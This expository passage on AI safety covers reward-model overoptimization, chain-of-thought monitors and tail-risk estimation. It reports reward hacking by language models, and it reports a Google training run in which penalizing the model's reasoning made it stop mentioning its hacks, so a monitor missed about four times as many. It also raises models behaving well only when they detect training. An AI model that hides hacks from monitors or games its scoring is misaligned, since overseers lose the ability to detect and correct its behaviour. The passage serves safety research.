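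Ordinary noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the score is real. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it makes the real gain smaller than the score suggests but never negative. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must behave differently at high scores, for example because the policy has reached answers unlike any the judge learned from.

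More training data and larger judges improved the results. An explicit penalty on KL divergence didn't improve quality at any given distance from the original model, and had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also measured average quality, so their formulas don't predict how often a filter would miss a rare catastrophe.

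### What more data buys

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data behind the judge. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The judge learns from M comparisons that someone chose in advance, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. If the policy may move at most K nats, its average gain is at most

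σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain stops growing once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), because the comparisons contain no more information. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this limit is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.17σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain to 4.33σ, only 4% more.

The proof uses two limits. First, a policy within K nats of one that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others. It can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

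The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M. A formula using ln M fitted the smallest judge's results almost as well, so returns diminish sharply, but the exact curve is somewhat uncertain.

Aouad and colleagues optimized by choosing among answers the original model had written, or by giving some of them more weight. Unlike reinforcement learning, neither method can reach an answer that the original model would practically never write. Their theory also assumes that nobody chooses new comparisons after seeing what the policy does, so it doesn't cover the obvious remedy of labeling the policy's latest outputs and retraining the judge, which is how DAgger and the injury project's adversarial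 training work.

*Direct preference optimization* trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model, but this doesn't solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this and related methods also get worse when the policy moves too far from the original. It lists longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning among the typical results of too much optimization.

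### A penalty on the wrong text

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this as well. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, tested such monitors on programming tasks in which models sometimes engaged in *reward hacking*, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A monitor that read the reasoning could be far better at detecting reward hacking than one that saw only the actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it watched.

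A natural next step is to penalize the model whenever its reasoning reveals a hack. Google did this by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details:

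- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features typical of hacks became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, so someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was getting better. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, so a monitor that relied on such mentions would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

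The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. However, this comparison involves only two small runs.

Training penalized the model only for hacks it mentioned, so it learned not to mention them, much as the Road Runner agent learned to go to the corner of the screen. This didn't require a plan to deceive the monitor. Unlike the Road Runner agent, the model wrote the text that its monitor read, so it could remove the evidence without changing what it did.

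This may be easier for some models than others. Cheng, who drew attention to Google's figures, notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

### The cost of keeping a monitor out of training

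Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A monitor stays informative for longer if training doesn't reward the model for satisfying it. Developers can still read the monitor's alarms, but they don't use them to set the reward.

Leaving the monitor out of the reward means giving up a benefit. *CoT Monitoring* reports that when optimization was light, adding the monitor to the reward made agents both more capable and better aligned. Without it, the model earns reward even for hacks that the monitor has detected. The alternative is to repair the tasks so that the hacks no longer earn reward, but this takes more work, and developers have to repeat it for each new kind of hack.

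The advice is also the opposite of what worked for the touchdown robots, which trained with their filter in place. But those robots gained nothing when the filter missed something, whereas a language model keeps the reward from a hack that goes undetected.

Developers can't avoid putting some pressure on a monitor, because they will use its alarms to decide which model to release. Selecting a model this way puts much less pressure on the monitor than training against it does, for the same reason that rejecting sentences does. If a company trains ten models independently and releases the one with the fewest alarms, the chance that it releases a model that hides its hacks is at most ten times the chance that a single training run produces such a model. But if the company adjusts its training method after each round of alarms, this limit no longer applies, and the method may slowly adapt to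 the monitor.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A monitor outside the training loop can still have misses that no test reveals. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. It argues that testers may never find an input that causes a catastrophe, while users with more time or money might. A model could also behave well whenever it detects signs that it is being trained.

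Let M(x) be the model's action on input x, and let C be a detector that outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic. In the proposal, C is too expensive to run on every action after training, so it can't simply serve as a filter. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from some chosen distribution, such as the inputs a team of testers might write. If C is also a neural network, M and C together form one large network, and the estimate could work like this:

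1. Describe the inputs by a probability distribution instead of a list of examples.
2. Calculate approximately how the first layer of the network transforms that distribution.
3. Repeat this for each layer.
4. At the last layer, read off the probability that the output is 1.

Suppose C raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one unusual situation activates all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as 1%.

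The simplest version of the method describes each layer with a multidimensional bell curve that has the right averages and correlations. This can be very inaccurate for rare events. For example, suppose an internal signal is 100 once in every 10,000 inputs and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 1. Under a bell curve with those values, the signal would practically never exceed 50, though it actually does so once in 10,000 inputs. A second version describes each layer as a sum of independent features. Its training objective may still leave out features that matter only in rare catastrophes, and the Alignment Research Center lists finding a better objective as a major open question.

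In the experiments the proposal mentions, these methods had not beaten *importance sampling*, an older technique that draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. If a dangerous kind of input is 10,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, each failure on such an input counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This works well when the tester knows roughly which inputs cause failures, but less well when failures come from inputs that nobody suspects.

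Even an accurate estimate would apply only to the chosen inputs and to the failures that C can recognize. The proposal also suggests searching for the input distribution with the highest estimated risk and then training the model to lower that estimate. This could remove dangers that no tester would find, but the model might instead learn to make the estimate too low without becoming safer.
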